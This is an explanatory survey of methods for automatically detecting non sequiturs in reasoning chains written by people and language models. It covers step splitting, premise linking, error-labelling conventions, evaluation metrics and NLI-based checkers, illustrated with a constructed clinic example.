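# Automated detection of non sequiturs in natural-language reasoning chains

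## What a non sequitur is and what a detector must decide

A non sequitur (Latin for "it does not follow") is a step in a piece of reasoning that its premises do not support to the standard the reasoning is meant to meet. The step may still be true. Automated detection means using software to mark such steps in reasoning written in ordinary language. Much of the current work on detection concerns language models, which write out long passages of working, called chains of thought, before they give an answer. The wider term, reasoning chain, covers any text that moves from given information to an answer through a series of steps, whether a person or a model wrote it. A step is one unit, usually a sentence or a short paragraph, that contains a claim based on what came before.

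Faulty reasoning often reaches a correct answer, so checking only the final answer, though easier, can miss errors. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited people with doctoral-level training in mathematics to read solutions written by twelve open models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained a faulty step on grade-school problems and 51.8% did on the hardest set, which was at olympiad level. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, adds that a bad intermediate step can do damage even when the answer is right, for instance when a student or a software agent relies on the working itself. The guide also distinguishes the soundness of a chain from its quality as an explanation. Whether a chain reflects the computation that produced the answer is a further question.

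### A clinic and its bonus

Consider a short chain about a medical clinic. It starts from three premises:

- P1. The clinic began sending text-message reminders on 1 March.
- P2. Its missed appointments fell by 20% between February and April.
- P3. A clinic in the network earns a bonus if and only if it cuts missed appointments by at least 10%.

Four steps follow them on the page:

- S1. The clinic cut its missed appointments by at least 10%.
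- S2. It earned the bonus.
- S3. The reminders caused the whole fall.
- S4. Without the reminders it would have earned no bonus.

S1 follows from P2 if "cut" refers only to the size of the fall, not its cause. S2 follows from S1 and P3 only if the clinic belongs to the network (and the bonus rule covers the same months, which is safe enough to assume). The clinic's membership is an unstated premise, a claim that a step needs but the text leaves out. An argument with an unstated premise is called an enthymeme.

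S3 is the non sequitur. The reminders could have contributed to the fall, but so could other things. Fewer people may be ill in April than in February, the clinic may have changed its opening hours, or February may have been a bad month. This mistake is traditionally called *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, "after this, therefore because of this". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives a similar example, in which someone credits a fourth-quarter drop in unemployment to the abolition of a petrol tax in the second quarter.

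If we accept S3, though, S4 is decent reasoning. If the reminders caused the whole fall, there would have been no fall without them, and the "only if" in P3 then rules out a bonus for a clinic in the network. S4 is a propagated error, meaning a step that follows from earlier steps, one of which was unsupported. S4 could still be true, since the clinic would have missed its target without the reminders if they accounted for more than half of the fall, but the chain doesn't support that either.

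### Faults that are easy to run together

A step that follows from a false premise is not a non sequitur. Suppose the clinic's records put the fall at 5%. P2 and S1 are then false, but S1 still follows from P2. Software that tests only whether steps follow should pass S1, and somebody has to check P2 against the records separately.

A chain can also misstate its premises, for example by writing 30% where P2 has 20%. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) calls this a failure of groundedness and contrasts it with a failure of validity, which concerns the inference. In its example, a step falsely claims that Einstein died in 1965. The step is ungrounded if the source material gives 1955, but invalid if the earlier steps give only his birth in 1879 and his age at death, 76, because the wrong date then comes from a bad inference.

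Arithmetic slips are awkward to classify. Suppose the clinic had 200 missed appointments in February and 160 in April, and the chain subtracts one from the other, gets 50, and reports a fall of 25%. That figure does not follow from the numbers, so it is a non sequitur on the definition above. Researchers still tend to classify slips separately, because a calculator can check them. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) has a language model check a step by itself for mathematical errors, and separately check it alongside its premises for logical inconsistency. Zheng and colleagues also had their annotators look for misunderstood concepts and missing conditions, so a "faulty step" in that benchmark is not always a failure of inference.

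A step can be irrelevant in two ways. "Text messages cost the clinic very little" is padding if it is true but the chain draws nothing from it. It becomes a non sequitur when the chain concludes from it that the clinic earned the bonus. Lee and Hockenmaier discuss padding in connection with what they call utility, a step's contribution to reaching the right answer. They also separate validity from coherence, which a chain loses when it skips something the reader needs. A chain that jumped from P2 and P3 to S2 would be less coherent, but S2 would be just as well supported.

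Researchers disagree most openly about propagated errors. Zheng and colleagues describe a solution that wrongly computes x = 2 when x should be 3, then does flawless algebra with the 2. They think the correctness of the later steps is debatable, so they ask only for the earliest error. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, carries errors forward into later steps and compares this with judging each step independently. Mukherjee and colleagues use their own label, "accumulation error", for a step that is valid in isolation but has at least one incorrect premise. Such a step therefore goes unjudged in the first scheme, counts as faulty or sound in the second depending on the setting, and gets its own category in the third. Comparisons between detectors mean little unless the reader knows which convention produced the labels.

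Question-begging arguments are bad reasoning, but they fall outside the definition of a non sequitur because their conclusions follow from their premises. In "The clinic earned the bonus, because the bonus is something it earned", the conclusion restates the premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fallacies likewise notes that nobody faults such arguments for invalidity. A detector that checks only whether the premises support the conclusion will therefore accept them.

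### Why deductive validity is too strict

An argument is deductively valid when its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. This relation between premises and conclusion is called entailment. A valid argument with true premises is sound.

An inference's form often guarantees that it is valid. "If p then q; p; therefore q" is valid whatever p and q stand for. In "Montreal is north of New York, so New York is south of Montreal", the conclusion must be true if the premise is, but this depends on what "north of" and "south of" mean. Replacing them with "colder than" and "larger than" keeps the form but makes the inference invalid. The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars called inferences that depend on the meanings of non-logical words material inferences. A traditional logician would treat the Montreal sentence as an enthymeme and add the missing rule that whenever one place is north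 of another, the second is south of the first. Sellars held that the inference was complete without this rule.

This dispute bears on S1, where the move from "fell by 20%" to "fell by at least 10%" depends on what the numbers mean. Software that checks only logical form cannot confirm the move until someone supplies the fact that 20 is greater than 10.

Sellars's other stock example, "It is raining, so the streets will be wet", is weaker. The streets will usually be wet, but someone may have covered them. The premise gives defeasible support, which makes a conclusion reasonable but can be overturned by further information. J. Anthony Blair, in *Judging Arguments*, calls an argument defeasible if it is rationally compelling but not deductively valid. His examples include strong inductive arguments, appeals to authority and moral arguments from rules that have exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia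 of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* adds inference to the best explanation, which is common in medicine, science and law, and arguments that combine several reasons, none of them decisive. For example, a witness, a ballistics report and a threatening email can together make a murder charge convincing even if none of them would alone.

Most reasoning outside mathematics is of this kind, so a detector that required deductive validity would flag nearly all of it. In the clinic chain, it would reject "the reminders probably helped" as well as S3. If the detector could freely add missing premises, it would pass everything, because, as Blair explains, any argument becomes valid once one adds the conditional "if these premises, then this conclusion". In his example, a man's train is late, and the conclusion is that he will be late for dinner. Adding "if his train has been delayed, he will be late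 for dinner" makes the argument valid, but the new premise is doubtful, because dinner may be running late too. Similarly, S3 becomes valid if one adds "if a clinic starts reminders and its missed appointments then fall by 20%, the reminders caused the whole fall".

Blair describes a more useful procedure, which is to look for counter-examples (circumstances that fit the premises but not the conclusion) and then ask how likely they are. If none is conceivable, the argument may be deductively valid. If a few are conceivable but far-fetched, it is strong, and if many are likely, it is weak. S1 has no counter-examples. S2 has one, a clinic outside the network, and how seriously to take it depends on the setting. In a memo from the network's own head office, it would be far-fetched. S3 has many ordinary ones. The wording of the conclusion also matters, since "the whole fall" is a far bigger claim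 than "some of the fall" on the same evidence. This is why the definition of a non sequitur mentions the standard that the reasoning claims. A step in a proof is meant to be certain, while a step in a diagnosis normally is not.

### Acceptability, relevance and sufficiency

Informal logic, the study of argument in everyday settings, has a test for such cases. Johnson and Blair's textbook *Logical Self-Defense* (1977) proposes, as an alternative to soundness, that a good argument has premises that are acceptable, relevant and sufficient. By the usual definitions, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on informal logic, premises are acceptable when they are true or otherwise reasonable, relevant when they give the conclusion any support, and sufficient when they give it enough support to warrant accepting it. Acceptability replaces the requirement that premises be true, while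 relevance and sufficiency together replace validity.

A non sequitur fails relevance or sufficiency. S3 fails only sufficiency, because the timing of the reminders has some bearing on what caused the fall but is not nearly enough to establish it. The argument from the price of text messages to the bonus fails relevance. The inference from S3 to S4 is fine, but S4 fails acceptability because it relies on S3. S2's stated premises are insufficient, but one more fact about the clinic would make them sufficient.

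Some critics call the relevance criterion redundant because evidence cannot be sufficient without being relevant. Blair accepts this but keeps the criterion because people do offer irrelevant reasons, and a judge has to set those aside before weighing the rest.

Some people use "non sequitur" more narrowly. In LibreTexts' *Non Sequitur*, a textbook entry, the philosopher Bradley Dowden says that people usually reserve the term for obviously weak arguments that have no more specific name. His example is advice not to buy a television today because it is Tuesday and Tuesdays are boring. Under that usage, S3 would be called a post hoc fallacy instead. Dowden also excludes passages that give no reason at all, though he notes that others include them. Including them is more practical for checking reasoning chains, because a step is also unsupported when a model writes "therefore" in front of a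 bare assertion.

The three criteria are hard to automate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fallacies observes that Johnson and Blair illustrated relevance and sufficiency with examples but left both as intuitive, undefined concepts. Thirty years later, in *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today*, Blair argued that the criteria still have a place, "but in much-modified roles". Because there is no formula for a computer to evaluate, people have to supply the judgement by labelling examples or writing instructions.

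### What goes in and what comes out

A detector takes the given information (a question, a document, a list of facts) and the chain, divided into steps. The simplest output is a flag or no flag for each step. Many detectors produce a score instead, and someone must choose the threshold below which a step is flagged. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) tries a range of thresholds for each model and keeps the one that gives the best result on validation data. That threshold may not suit a different subject.

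The first-error task requires less of a detector. As Zheng and colleagues define it, the detector receives a problem and steps numbered 0 to n − 1, and returns the number of the earliest faulty step, or −1 if every step is correct. For the clinic chain the natural answer is 2, which is S3 because numbering starts at zero. A strict annotator might answer 1 because S2 omits a crucial condition, and would then mark an answer of 2 wrong. Such disputes arise in mathematics too. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of their solutions during annotation, mainly because they required three of at most five experts to agree. Among the faulty solutions they kept from the hardest set of olympiad-level problems, the first three experts had all agreed on only 47.8%.

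A detector's verdicts also depend on what its builders took "valid" to mean. Lee and Hockenmaier found several definitions in use. Some researchers require that earlier steps entail the new one. Others require only that the new step not contradict them, and work in mathematics usually requires that the step be correct. S3 fails the first definition and passes the second, since nothing in P1 to P3 contradicts it. Whether it passes the third depends on what happened at the clinic. Only the first definition, loosened to allow defeasible support, picks out non sequiturs.

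### Measuring how well a detector does

A detector can err by raising a false alarm, which means flagging a sound step, or by a miss, which means passing a faulty one. Suppose a test set has 100 steps, of which 10 are faulty, and a detector produces these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty steps | 6 | 4 (misses) |
| Sound steps | 6 (false alarms) | 84 |

Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 6 out of 12, or 0.50. Recall is the share of faulty steps that the detector catches, here 6 out of 10, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.55. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers, so flagging every step (precision 0.10, recall 1.00) gives an F1 of only 0.18. Accuracy is a poor guide because this detector classifies 90 of the 100 steps correctly, and so would one that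 never flagged anything.

F1 depends heavily on which class is treated as the target. *MPBench* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning about text and images, combines an F1 for correct steps with a "negative F1" for errors and weights them equally by default. The detector in the table has an F1 of 0.94 for sound steps and 0.55 for faulty ones, which average to 0.74, but only the 0.55 measures how well it finds faults.

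Precision also depends on how common faults are. If only 10 of 1,000 steps were faulty, this detector, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, would catch 6 of them and raise 66 false alarms. Its precision would drop to about 8%.

F1 means something different in first-error tests. Zheng and colleagues define it as the harmonic mean of a detector's accuracy on faulty chains, where it must name the first faulty step, and its accuracy on sound chains, where it must return −1. They chose this measure to balance excessive criticism against missed errors. If a detector names the first faulty step in 30 of 60 faulty chains and returns −1 for 36 of 40 sound ones, its accuracies are 0.50 and 0.90, and its F1 is 0.64. A detector that always returned −1 would score 0 because its accuracy on faulty chains would be 0.

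Each accuracy is calculated within its own group, so the proportion of faulty chains in the test set does not affect this score as it does precision. But long chains make the task harder. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, independently of one another, will correctly pass a sound ten-step chain only about 60% of the time. A first-error F1 of 0.64 and a step-level F1 of 0.55 are therefore not comparable.

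### The families of tools

Several kinds of software do this. Natural language inference (NLI) models label a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral, using "entailment" in the looser sense of what a reader would normally infer. Logic solvers test a step mechanically after autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary language into a formal logic or proof language. A process reward model (PRM) is trained to score each step for correctness, whereas an outcome reward model (ORM) scores a whole chain by whether its final answer is right. A critic is a general language model prompted to judge the steps. Lee and Hockenmaier place generative verifiers, which write a rationale before giving a score, midway between critics and PRMs. Two other kinds come from the study of everyday argument. Argument-mining systems find premises and conclusions in running prose and try to recover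 the unstated ones. Fallacy detectors look for named kinds of bad argument, sometimes using argumentation schemes. These are recurring patterns, such as the appeal to expert opinion, that come with critical questions a good instance must answer.

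## Splitting a chain into steps and linking each step to its premises

A model's output is running text, without the numbered steps of the clinic chain, so a detector first needs a rule for where each step begins and ends. It must also identify whether each step contains a claim and which earlier statements the step relies on.

### Where a step begins and ends

Most researchers split a chain at blank lines, because models tend to leave one between thoughts. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) links this practice to PRM800K, OpenAI's large set of human step labels, and notes that researchers have done little to validate any splitting method. According to *TRACES* (2026), a paper on stopping a model's reasoning early, the literature has no agreed definition of a step.

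Splitting a chain at blank lines may not separate its logical steps, because blank lines follow layout. Zheng and colleagues found that some solutions were divided into short, incomplete fragments, while others had several inferences in one paragraph. They replaced every line break with a space and had a language model insert new line breaks. The model altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of solutions, and they dropped any solution whose final answer changed.

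A reader or checker can miss an inference when a step is too long. Suppose the clinic chain is written as one sentence: "Missed appointments fell by 20%, well over the 10% it needed, so the clinic earned its bonus, and it has the reminders to thank for the whole improvement." This sentence contains S1, S2 and S3. If a checker flagged it, the reader would not know which inference failed, and a checker could easily pass it because most of it is fine.

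A step that is too short is separated from its premises. If the chain reads "The fall was 20%. The target was 10%. So that's enough," the last sentence can't be understood by itself. To avoid this, *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) joins any step shorter than 12 tokens (words or pieces of words) to the next one. *TRACES* points out that one step in mathematics often takes several sentences, so splitting at every sentence causes a similar problem there.

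Other methods use a model for more of the splitting. *CoTJudger* (2026) makes the first cuts with a simple rule, then has a language model list, by number, which pieces to merge or split, so the model never rewrites the text. *StepWiser* (2025) trains the chain-writing model to divide its own reasoning into chunks, each with a single purpose.

There is little evidence on how much the choice of where to split matters. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) had PRMs pick the best of ten solutions to each problem in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. They split the solutions either at blank lines or at words that signal reflection, such as "reconsider". Their own PRM chose correctly for 50% of problems with blank lines and 53% with reflection words, a difference of one problem out of 30. The results for the three other PRMs also differed by at most one problem.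 However, the test doesn't measure whether a PRM flags the right step, and a PRM can pick a correct solution even if it flags the wrong steps.

### Which steps make a claim

Much of a long chain is not inference. *Thought Anchors* (2025) uses a language model to sort sentences into eight roles: restating the problem, planning, recalling facts, computing, expressing doubt or backtracking, pulling results together, checking, and giving the final answer.

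Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, use the same roles in ReasonDiag, a tool that displays a chain and marks suspected errors. They also use a model to classify each sentence as verifiable or not. A verifiable sentence contains a claim that can be checked against outside facts or by logic, unlike "Let us consider this approach". Their test set has 13 long chains with 2,030 sentences, of which 1,171 (58%) were verifiable.

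A sentence can be a non sequitur only if it is presented as following from something. "The Hubble Space Telescope was launched in 1992" is checkable (and false), but it isn't a non sequitur if the model is just recalling it. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024) therefore sorts steps by whether they need support from world knowledge, earlier steps, or both. A recalled claim needs a source, and testing whether it follows from the previous sentence would wrongly flag it.

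Sorting can also remove content that matters. "Since the reminders caused the whole fall, let's work out what they saved" looks like a plan, but its first clause states S3. Dropping expressions of doubt is also risky. In Chen and colleagues' user study, a participant traced a chain in which the model first recalled figures for a baseball player's 1977 statistics with the words "but I'm not sure". Later steps used those figures as established facts, without new evidence. A filter that removed the hedged sentence would hide this unjustified gain in confidence.

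### Linking a step to what it uses

Premise linking means finding, for each step, the earlier statements it uses. Mukherjee and colleagues call a chain with these links a premise-augmented reasoning chain, or PARC. They define the premises of a step sᵢ as a set Pᵢ of earlier steps, counting the question as step 0, with two properties:

- Verifiability: Pᵢ alone is enough to verify sᵢ.
- Minimality: without any one member of Pᵢ, sᵢ can no longer be verified.

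Strictly, this applies only to sound steps, since no set of statements about the clinic verifies S3. In practice, the researchers ask a model which earlier steps the new one directly relies on, which can be answered for faulty steps too.

In the clinic example, an arrow runs from each statement to every step that uses it. S1 receives an arrow from P2, S2 from S1 and P3, S3 from P1 and P2, and S4 from S3 and P3. No path runs from S3 to S2, so a reader who rejects S3 has to give up S4 but can keep the claim about the bonus in S2. The order on the page is a worse guide to which steps to reject, because if the writer had put S3 first, discarding everything after the first mistake would have removed S1 and S2 as well.

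This graph doesn't include the clinic's membership of the network because the chain never states it. Mukherjee and colleagues handle such gaps in mathematics by treating general mathematical principles as part of the question. That doesn't help here because the clinic's membership isn't a general principle.

They tried having a model list all of a step's premises at once and having it judge each earlier step separately, which takes 45 queries for a ten-step chain instead of ten. On grade-school problems with correct final answers, judging steps separately raised GPT-4o's recall of premises from 94% to 99% but cut its precision from 89% to 75%. The model tended to include premises of premises. In the clinic graph, it would list P2 as a premise of S4, though P2 supports S4 only through S3.

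Their dataset has 607 chains on mathematics problems, 190 of them with errors inserted by GPT-4o. The reference labels came from o1-preview, so the results mostly measure agreement with a stronger model. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples and found problems with four premise annotations and five error annotations. Llama 3.1 70B, listing premises all at once, found 96–98% of them across four sources of problems, with precision between 70% and 81%. The much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B found only 60–73%. Recall matters more than precision here because an extra premise does little harm, while a missing one can make a sound step look unsupported.

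The researchers then had models check each step against its premises alone instead of the whole preceding chain. On grade-school problems, GPT-4o's average accuracy rose from 69% to 80%. For Llama 3.1 70B, on chains with wrong final answers, accuracy changed as follows:

| Type of step | Whole chain | Premises only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 97% | 89% |
| Has its own error | 61% | 75% |
| Valid, but built on an error | 12% | 58% |

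Better judgement explains only part of the jump in the last row. When the model saw the whole chain, it had to recognise inherited errors itself, whereas in the other condition a program found them by following the links from steps already marked as faulty. The change could also make weak models less accurate. On competition problems, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on chains with correct answers fell from 91% to 51%, and its overall average fell from 60% to 55%.

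ReasonDiag uses GPT-5 to build what Chen and colleagues call a premise tree, with the same list-all-at-once method but only the verifiable sentences. A web-based fact-checker and a logic solver then test the steps. Averaged over the 13 chains, ReasonDiag had a recall of 0.80 and a precision of 0.31, compared with 0.66 and 0.43 for GPT-5 with a simple yes-or-no prompt. About 44% of ReasonDiag's false alarms were propagated from earlier flags. In one chain, the fact-checker rejected a true statement, that any sum of consecutive integers is a difference of two triangular numbers, which caused a run of 18 steps to be flagged. The links spread false alarms as readily as real errors, but they also let a person clear all 18 flags by correcting one.

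### Labelling what comes after a mistake

Zheng and colleagues label only the first error in a chain, so annotators don't have to decide how to label S4. But they also don't record any later, unrelated non sequitur.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) labels every step as strictly as a competition marker would. Any step derived from a mistake counts as wrong, even if the derivation is good, so the labels don't distinguish steps that contain their own mistake from steps that inherit one. The annotators spent over 500 hours on 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems, and marked 780 of the steps incorrect.

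In Mukherjee and colleagues' data, 741 of the 1,505 faulty steps were valid inferences from faulty premises, so a lenient annotator and a strict one would disagree about nearly half of the steps that either might call wrong. A single yes-or-no label can't record both that S4 follows from S3 and that the chain gives no good reason to believe S4.

### Mistakes that a chain takes back

Recent reasoning models often write "Wait, no" and start again. Suppose the clinic chain continued: "Actually, February may just have been a bad month, so the reminders might explain only part of the fall." This withdraws S3 and therefore S4, which leaves open whether S3 should still count as an error.

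Yang and colleagues label a step incorrect if it builds on an earlier mistake. Once a step fixes the mistake or begins a sound new approach, they label steps correct again. They tested three existing PRMs on solutions that all reached the right answer. The PRMs accepted 98%, 93% and 79% of the solutions with no faulty steps, but 88%, 59% and 27% of those with mistakes corrected in later steps. The researchers treat this drop as a weakness, and it is one if the job is to predict whether the final answer is correct. But those solutions did contain faulty steps, so a low score may partly reflect a real error.

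Researchers also disagree on how to identify the faulty step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) has a model read the rest of the chain and mark a step incorrect if later text corrects a flaw in it. *Right Is Not Enough* also shows the model the later text, but tells it to judge only whether the step follows from the problem and the earlier steps.

Judging a step by whether the model later changed its mind can mislead, because a model's second thoughts are not always better than its first. In a geometry problem that Yang and colleagues reproduce, a point C lies on a 120-degree arc between A and B. The model gives angle ACB as 60 degrees, doubts it, and settles on 60 again. The right answer is 120, but this method would mark the step as correct because the model kept its answer. He, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors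 in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* that about 68% of the reflections in their long chains did not lead to the right answer.

By this report's definition, S3 is still a non sequitur after it has been retracted, because its premises never supported it. If the premise graph has no path from S3 to the final answer, the answer does not depend on S3. A good dataset would record both the error and the retraction. A suggestion such as "Could the reminders have caused the whole fall?" is not a non sequitur, because it makes no claim.

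### Why scores from different datasets are hard to compare

Pandit and colleagues scored the same solutions in three ways: by labels on every step, by whether the whole solution was correct, and by the location of the first error. Each score is calculated like the F1 in first-error tests, then multiplied by 100. These are some of the results for models available in 2025:

| Detector | Every step | Whole solution | First error |
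|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| o4-mini | 68.1 | 81.7 | 57.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro is well ahead of o4-mini at labelling every step but behind it at finding the first error. The ranking on first errors reversed when the researchers changed the prompt to ask for a label on every step and took the first step marked wrong. Gemini rose to 62.8 and o4-mini fell to 53.4.

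The choice of unit also matters. He et al. had GPT-4 group steps separated by blank lines into sections, averaging 16 per chain, and annotators labelled the sections. Chen et al. took their 13 chains from that dataset but relabelled them sentence by sentence, partly because the original labels left out some errors that the model later corrected. When they adapted He et al.'s section-level prompt to sentences, GPT-5's recall was 0.04, compared with 0.66 for the simple yes-or-no prompt. The prompts differ in more than their unit, so the unit may not explain the whole gap.

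The same model can score very differently on two benchmarks for the same task. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores 78.3 at finding the first error on Zheng and colleagues' benchmark and 37.3 on Pandit and colleagues'. The second benchmark has harder problems, takes its solutions from stronger models and divides them into steps differently. Its annotators also rejected steps that cited a result without justifying it properly. Nobody can tell from the two scores how much each difference contributes to the drop.

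## Checking steps with natural language inference models

Once a program has split a chain into steps, it can test each one with a natural language inference (NLI) model. The program supplies earlier statements as the premise and the step as the hypothesis, and the model returns probabilities for entailment, neutral and contradiction that add up to one. With invented scores, part of the clinic chain might come out like this:

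| Premise | Step | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2 | S1 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| P1 to P3, S1, S2 | S3 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| P1 to P3, S1, S2 | S4 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| P1 to P3, S1, S2, S3 | S4 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Most non sequiturs, including S3, should be labeled "neutral", so a checker that flags only contradictions will miss them. S4's score depends almost entirely on whether its premises include S3.

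### What NLI models learn from their training data

Unlike a logic solver, an NLI model needs no translation into formal logic. It learns what counts as entailment from examples. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) describes how crowd workers, people paid to do small tasks online, produced the large training sets SNLI and MultiNLI. Each worker read a premise, such as the caption of a photograph, and wrote three hypotheses: one definitely true given the premise, one that might be true, and one definitely not true. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the examples in SNLI's instructions were "There are animals outdoors" (entailed), a sentence about puppies running to catch a stick (neutral), and one about the pets sitting on a couch (contradictory).

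By strict logic, the couch sentence contradicts nothing, because it could be about two other animals. The workers took both sentences to describe the same scene, as most readers would. This looser standard suits ordinary reasoning, in which people leave obvious things unsaid, but it also means a model may accept a step that merely sounds natural after its premises.

The workers' habits left clues to the labels in the data. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. It chose the right label for 67% of SNLI's test pairs and 52–54% of MultiNLI's, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label. Words like "nobody" and "never" were associated with contradiction, because workers often contradicted a premise by negating it. "Because" was associated with neutral, since adding a reason was an easy way to write something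 that might be true. The best of three NLI models given both premise and hypothesis was right on 93% of the SNLI pairs that the classifier had labelled correctly, but on only 73% of the others. Other datasets have similar problems. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a study in which models given only the hypothesis did better than always choosing the most common label on six of ten datasets.

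NLI models also relied on word overlap. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models accepted a hypothesis if it was made of words from the premise. They built a test set, HANS, with many pairs where this shortcut gives the wrong answer. Such a pair might be "Every clinic that earned a bonus used reminders" and "Every clinic that used reminders earned a bonus", which use the same words, though the second does not follow from the first. Models trained on MultiNLI did very poorly on HANS, including BERT, which was one of the best models at the time.

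Both shortcuts would make a detector of non sequiturs unreliable. A model that ignores the premises cannot tell whether a step follows from them. It might reject S4 for containing "no bonus", or any step that gives a reason with "because". Relying on word overlap causes the opposite error, accepting bad steps, because a bad step in a chain usually reuses the vocabulary of the steps before it. These findings are about models from 2018 and 2019, and newer ones may behave differently. Running a detector again with the premises removed, or swapped for those of another problem, tests whether it uses them. If it flags much the same steps, it isn't checking whether they follow from the premises.

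### Turning the probabilities into a score

Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, proposed 18 automatic measures of a chain's quality. Two of them use the contradiction probability from an NLI model, written p_contr here. For a chain with steps h₁ to h_N and source sentences s₁ to s_T, they are:

- Self-consistency = 1 − the largest p_contr(hᵢ, hⱼ) over all pairs of steps with j < i
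- Source-consistency = 1 − the largest p_contr(hᵢ, sⱼ) over all steps and source sentences

A single contradictory pair therefore gives the whole chain a low score. To score one step, a program can keep i fixed and search only over j. If no premise contradicts S3 with a probability above 0.05, S3's source-consistency is at least 0.95. These measures would flag a chain containing the claim that missed appointments had risen, but they can't detect a step that only lacks support.

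Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *ReCEval*, added a test for entailment. They first divide each step into units, usually one conclusion and any premises stated alongside it. "Missed appointments fell by 20%, so the clinic cut them by at least 10%" has one of each. They then compute two scores:

- Intra-step correctness = p_entail(the step's premise units, its conclusion)
- Inter-step correctness = 1 − the largest p_contr(r, the step's conclusion), where r is any piece of the given information or any earlier conclusion

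On each measure, the chain gets the score of its worst step. A neutral conclusion now scores low on the intra-step measure, which would catch "Missed appointments fell after the reminders began, so the reminders caused the whole fall." But S3 as written in the clinic chain contains no premise to check its conclusion against, and the inter-step test again detects only contradictions.

Prasad and colleagues recognised that strict entailment also penalises good informal steps that leave out a premise, so they offer a softer score based on how much the premises help a language model predict the conclusion. For premises x and conclusion y, the score is log g(y given x) − log g′(y given nothing), where g and g′ are the probabilities from two trained models. It tests whether the premises are relevant more than whether they are sufficient. For example, knowing when the reminders began makes "the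 reminders caused the whole fall" much easier to predict without making it well supported.

Both groups evaluated their measures with Somers' D. D is calculated over all pairs of one chain with a given error and one without it. It is the share of pairs that the measure ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Errors inserted by a program are evidently much easier to find than the ones models make by themselves. On chains with inserted errors, ReCEval's correctness scores reached 0.89 for invented content and 0.88 for negated statements. On real chains that people had marked for logical errors, they reached only 0.25 for grade-school mathematics and 0.16 for questions about a passage. The best ROSCOE measures did slightly worse on the real chains, at 0.22 and 0.10. If there are no ties, a D of 0.25 means ranking about 62% of pairs correctly.

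Golovneva and colleagues also found that scores distinguished sound chains from altered ones well within a dataset, but shifted from one dataset to another. In one case, a threshold that worked on one dataset would have flagged nearly every chain in another, including the unaltered ones.

### Choosing the premise

The premise can be the given facts alone, each earlier statement in turn, or all the earlier text together. If it is the given facts alone, S3 cannot support S4, so both correctly get low scores. But the NLI model then has to make every intermediate inference at once. The thirtieth step of a proof may follow from the original facts only through the 29 steps before it, and a model that can't make all those inferences together will wrongly flag it as a non sequitur.

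Comparing a step with one earlier statement at a time keeps each comparison short, like the caption-length pairs in SNLI. This works reasonably well for contradictions, where one conflicting statement is enough. For negated steps, Prasad and colleagues found that Somers' D rose from 0.79 when they compared each step with only the one before it to 0.84 with the last two and 0.90 with all previous steps. Entailment, however, often requires several premises together. For example, S2 follows from S1 and P3 jointly (if the clinic belongs to the network), but neither supports it alone.

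Using all the earlier text solves that problem, but it also makes earlier errors part of the premises. In the invented scores, S4 gets 0.95 because its premises include S3, which itself gets only 0.10. Premise linking doesn't remove S3 either, unless the program also tracks which premises have failed.

### How well people and models judge entailment

All these methods depend on the quality of their entailment judgements. *Minds versus Machines* (Sanyal, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared crowd workers with language models on 1,000 items, 100 from each of ten datasets. Some items were standard NLI pairs. Others came from reading-comprehension questions or written explanations, and their premises usually ran to several sentences. Each item was labelled "support" or "not support", which suits non sequitur detection because neutral and contradictory hypotheses both count as unsupported.

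Most of the language models answered the question "Given the premise, is the hypothesis correct?" Where they could, the researchers turned the answer into a score, p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)), and counted anything above 0.5 as support. This wording is a little risky because a model could reasonably answer "yes" to a true hypothesis that the premise does not support.

The results are in macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the two labels. GPT-4 scored 0.75, people 0.73, GPT-3.5 0.68, and RoBERTa, a smaller model trained on NLI data, 0.63. Specialised training had made RoBERTa good at a narrow version of the task. It beat GPT-4 on one of the NLI datasets, 0.92 to 0.86, but scored only 0.41 on a set of school reading-comprehension questions, where GPT-4 scored 0.68.

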